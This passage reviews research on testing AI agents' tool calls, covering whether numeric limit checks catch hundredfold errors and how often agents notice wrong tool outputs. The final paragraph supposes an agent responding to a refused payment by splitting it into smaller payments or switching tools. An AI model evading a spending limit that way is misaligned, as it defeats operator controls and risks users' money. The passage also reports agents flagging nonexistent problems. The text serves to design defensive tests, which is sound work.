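No published study appears to have multiplied the numbers in agents' tool calls by 10, 100 or 1,000 and counted how many a numeric check stopped. The closest study is *Ajar* (2026), which alters tool calls to test agents' defences and moves numeric arguments to their boundary values. This method can show whether a $500 limit takes effect at $500.01, but not how many hundredfold errors would stay below $500. *Ajar* also changes only one argument at a time, so it would not cover a swap of price and quantity like the one in the J-Com order.

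Other studies plant different faults. *Mutation Testing for Multi-Agent Workflows* (2026) changes which agents can pass work to each other and which tools they may use. Li and colleagues made 219 changes to the values sent to public services, mostly to words and codes. *The Hallucination Snowball* (2026) makes changes of 15% to 40% to dollar amounts passed between agents, far smaller than the change a misplaced zero would cause.

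Kraishan (2026) tested whether agents notice faults in what a tool returns in *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*. Six models worked on 24 tasks while their tools occasionally returned an error message or a plausible wrong value, such as a number off by 20% to 60%. The agents treated the result as a problem in 91.3% of trials with an error message and 58.8% of those with a wrong value. They also reported a problem in 26.8% of trials where nothing was wrong. Telling them to check each result made no difference. Agents might notice a hundredfold error more often, but a developer would need to test that.

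Replaying logged calls tests the check but not the agent's response to it. An agent might correct a refused amount, split it into smaller payments or try another tool. To find out, a developer can let the agent run in the same safe copy of the system, plant a wrong figure in a document it reads, and add up all the money it tries to send after the refusal. Each case needs more than one run because agents can vary even without a fault. When Kraishan ran the same model on the same task twice without any fault, the two runs ended in the same state only 63.3% of the time.
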